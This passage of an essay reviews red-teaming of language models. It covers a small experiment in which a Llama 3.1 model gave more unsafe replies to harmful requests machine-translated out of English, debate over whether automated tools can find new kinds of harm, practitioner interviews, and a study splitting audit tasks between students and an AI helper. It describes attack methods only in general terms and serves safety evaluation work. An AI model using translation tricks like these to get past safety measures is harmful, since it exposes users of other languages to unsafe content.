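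Gaikwad finds the same pattern in other fields. Academic cryptographers spent years testing the mathematics of bank security, but a 1993 survey found that almost all fraud at cash machines came from faulty installation and human procedures. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen, mostly on light-skinned people. Decades later, a study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. In both fields, the tests were sound for what they covered, but it took outsiders to find the problem.

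For evidence from AI, he tested a small Llama 3.1 model on 75 harmful requests, in English and in machine translations into five other languages. Some requests came with a passage of background text, labeled "context" in the table.

| | English | Five other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies to plain requests | 0 of 50 | 11 of 250 |
| Unsafe replies to requests with context | 0 of 25 | 24 of 125 |
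| Total | 0 of 75 | 35 of 375 (9.3%) |

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0013), although the calculation treats five translations of one request as independent tests. Each of the other languages also had more unsafe replies than English. However, a small language model rated all the replies and no native speakers checked its ratings, so mistakes in translation or rating could explain part of the gap.

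Even if the gap is real, it supports only part of the argument. The experiment tested the same 75 harms in every language, so it can show that a test left out a language, but not that it left out a kind of harm. The experiment was also fully automated. Once Gaikwad had set the program to test Hindi or Yoruba, it needed no human red-teamer to find failures that the English test had missed. He also cites an automated system that found up to 195% more failures in multi-turn non-English conversations than in single-turn English ones, but that comparison changes both the language and the length of the conversation.

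He cites better evidence from a test in which 155 African experts wrote the questions. Its results showed that tests designed around English overstated how safe models were in other languages. But they don't show that a program couldn't have proposed the same questions.

Gaikwad argues that user reports may not fill the gaps after release, because databases of AI incidents rely mostly on English-language news and so are also less likely to record complaints from people the original test overlooked. This seems right, though it applies less to a company that reads complaints in its users' own languages.

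### Can a program widen the list?

The obvious reply to Gaikwad is to have a program suggest missing harms as well as search for known ones. Language models are trained on text about many more cultures and professions than any red team includes, and they can generate hundreds of possible new categories of harm in minutes.

Current systems mostly search within categories that people have already chosen. *CART* (2026) usefully finds untested combinations of risks and model abilities, but someone has to list those risks and abilities first. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores attacks on novelty, defined as their distance from known examples, and separately counts how many of six preset categories they reach. A program can therefore earn a high novelty score by finding a new way to produce a known harm. The "novel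 issues" that Google reports may include harms that nobody had listed, or they may only be new examples of familiar ones.

Employing people doesn't guarantee a wider search either. One expert Ren and colleagues interviewed received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat them. A program could do much of that job. Of the 22 practitioners Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 10 reused existing collections of prompts without revising them, and so inherited their categories of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's plans for open-ended internal red-teaming at 10% because its expert human testers would look for problems only within preset categories.

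Gaikwad is right that success on a fixed list of harms is no evidence about harms the list omits, but this applies to human red-teamers too. His stronger claim is that spotting a missing harm usually takes familiarity with the place where it occurs. The private tutor described by Kim and colleagues used such knowledge to base an attack on how local parents talk. Gaikwad says he would be proved wrong by an automated attacker that starts from an English-centred list and finds local harms as often as local residents do. A developer could test this by giving a language model and a group of residents one day each to propose harms, then having a second group of residents judge which proposals are real and new.

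### What red-teamers think of the tools

Of the 15 red-teamers in Ren and colleagues' main interviews, 11 had high hopes for automation but did not rely on the available tools. They called the tools inaccurate, weak or "not consistent with our needs". One said that detecting harmful content often takes human thinking. The study appeared in 2025, so their complaints may not apply to newer tools.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) offers a more mundane reason for the low adoption of AI red-teaming tools. Many began as research code that isn't regularly maintained and wasn't designed for use at scale. A tester with a week to assess a product may reasonably prefer writing prompts by hand to fixing an unmaintained tool.

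Newer evidence from a related job shows that people can adopt such tools quickly without handing over control. *Beyond Automation* (2026) surveyed 167 penetration testers, who break into computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. In the previous year, 95.2% had used tools based on language models. In 92.9% of the relevant answers, testers reported using these tools in at least about a quarter of cases when analysing weaknesses and choosing what to attack. Yet only 44.2% rated the tools capable of doing that work alone or with limited human checking. Penetration testers can usually confirm that a break-in worked, so the share giving that rating might be lower for subtle harms such as stereotyping.

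### Sharing the work

Some of Ren and colleagues' interviewees described ways to combine human and automated work. One used scripts to collect examples of misinformation from the web, found few good ones, and had ChatGPT rewrite single pieces into many variants, a method the whole team adopted. Another thought that experts from each field should write the first examples and principles for an automated tool, since a program has nothing to build on in a new field.

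In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) tested a fuller division of labour on a chatbot that gives shopping advice.

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Think of attempts | AI suggests; the red-teamer chooses, edits or writes their own |
| Read replies and decide what to try next | Red-teamer |
| Spot possible failures | AI flags; the red-teamer confirms or dismisses |
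| Write the report | AI drafts; the red-teamer edits |
| Group reports from many sessions | AI |
| Decide which failures matter | The company's safety staff |

In one experiment, 71 students, most of them new to red-teaming, spent 12 minutes working with an AI's help and 12 minutes without it, in either order. Their average success rate was 14.2% with help and 4.0% without it. With help, they also tried more strategies (3.3 on average, compared with 2.5), but they looked for about the same number of kinds of failure (2.6, compared with 2.4). Even without help, the group as a whole covered every kind of failure on the researchers' list.

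The checking worked less well. The AI flagged a failure in 275 of 310 replies, although only 51 of the attempts counted as successful, and several students complained that it flagged harmless replies. Students still recorded the same kind of failure as the AI in 96% of the flagged cases and submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. One student admitted not really thinking about the reports when working with the AI. The students rated 43% of replies as high or critical in severity with the AI's help and 14% without it. If these labels influenced which attacks counted as successful, part of the higher success rate could also come from the AI's suggestions.

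The students had little time and nothing at stake, so professionals might check more carefully. But the result is a reason for caution about designs that rely on a person to approve a program's proposals. Red-teamers could record their own verdict before they see the AI's. Organisers could also plant a few incorrect flags to measure how often people accept them, just as they plant harmful items to measure how often raters miss them.

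Suggestions can also narrow people's ideas. Six students said the AI's examples had shaped or limited their own attempts, while 24 said the suggestions helped them think of attacks they might otherwise have missed. Red-teamers could therefore start without suggestions and turn to them when they run out of ideas. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that, in the long term, automation should also leave people room to develop their skills and make meaningful decisions. A red-teamer who only approves a program's suggestions gets little practice at finding what the program missed.

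After people have found and confirmed a failure, programs are well suited to varying the original attempt to see how far the problem extends, then rerunning those attempts after each fix. The four industry practitioners whom Park and colleagues interviewed wanted records detailed enough for this. They also wanted someone to keep testing the AI helpers, because an outdated AI attacker that finds nothing can make an unsafe chatbot look safe.
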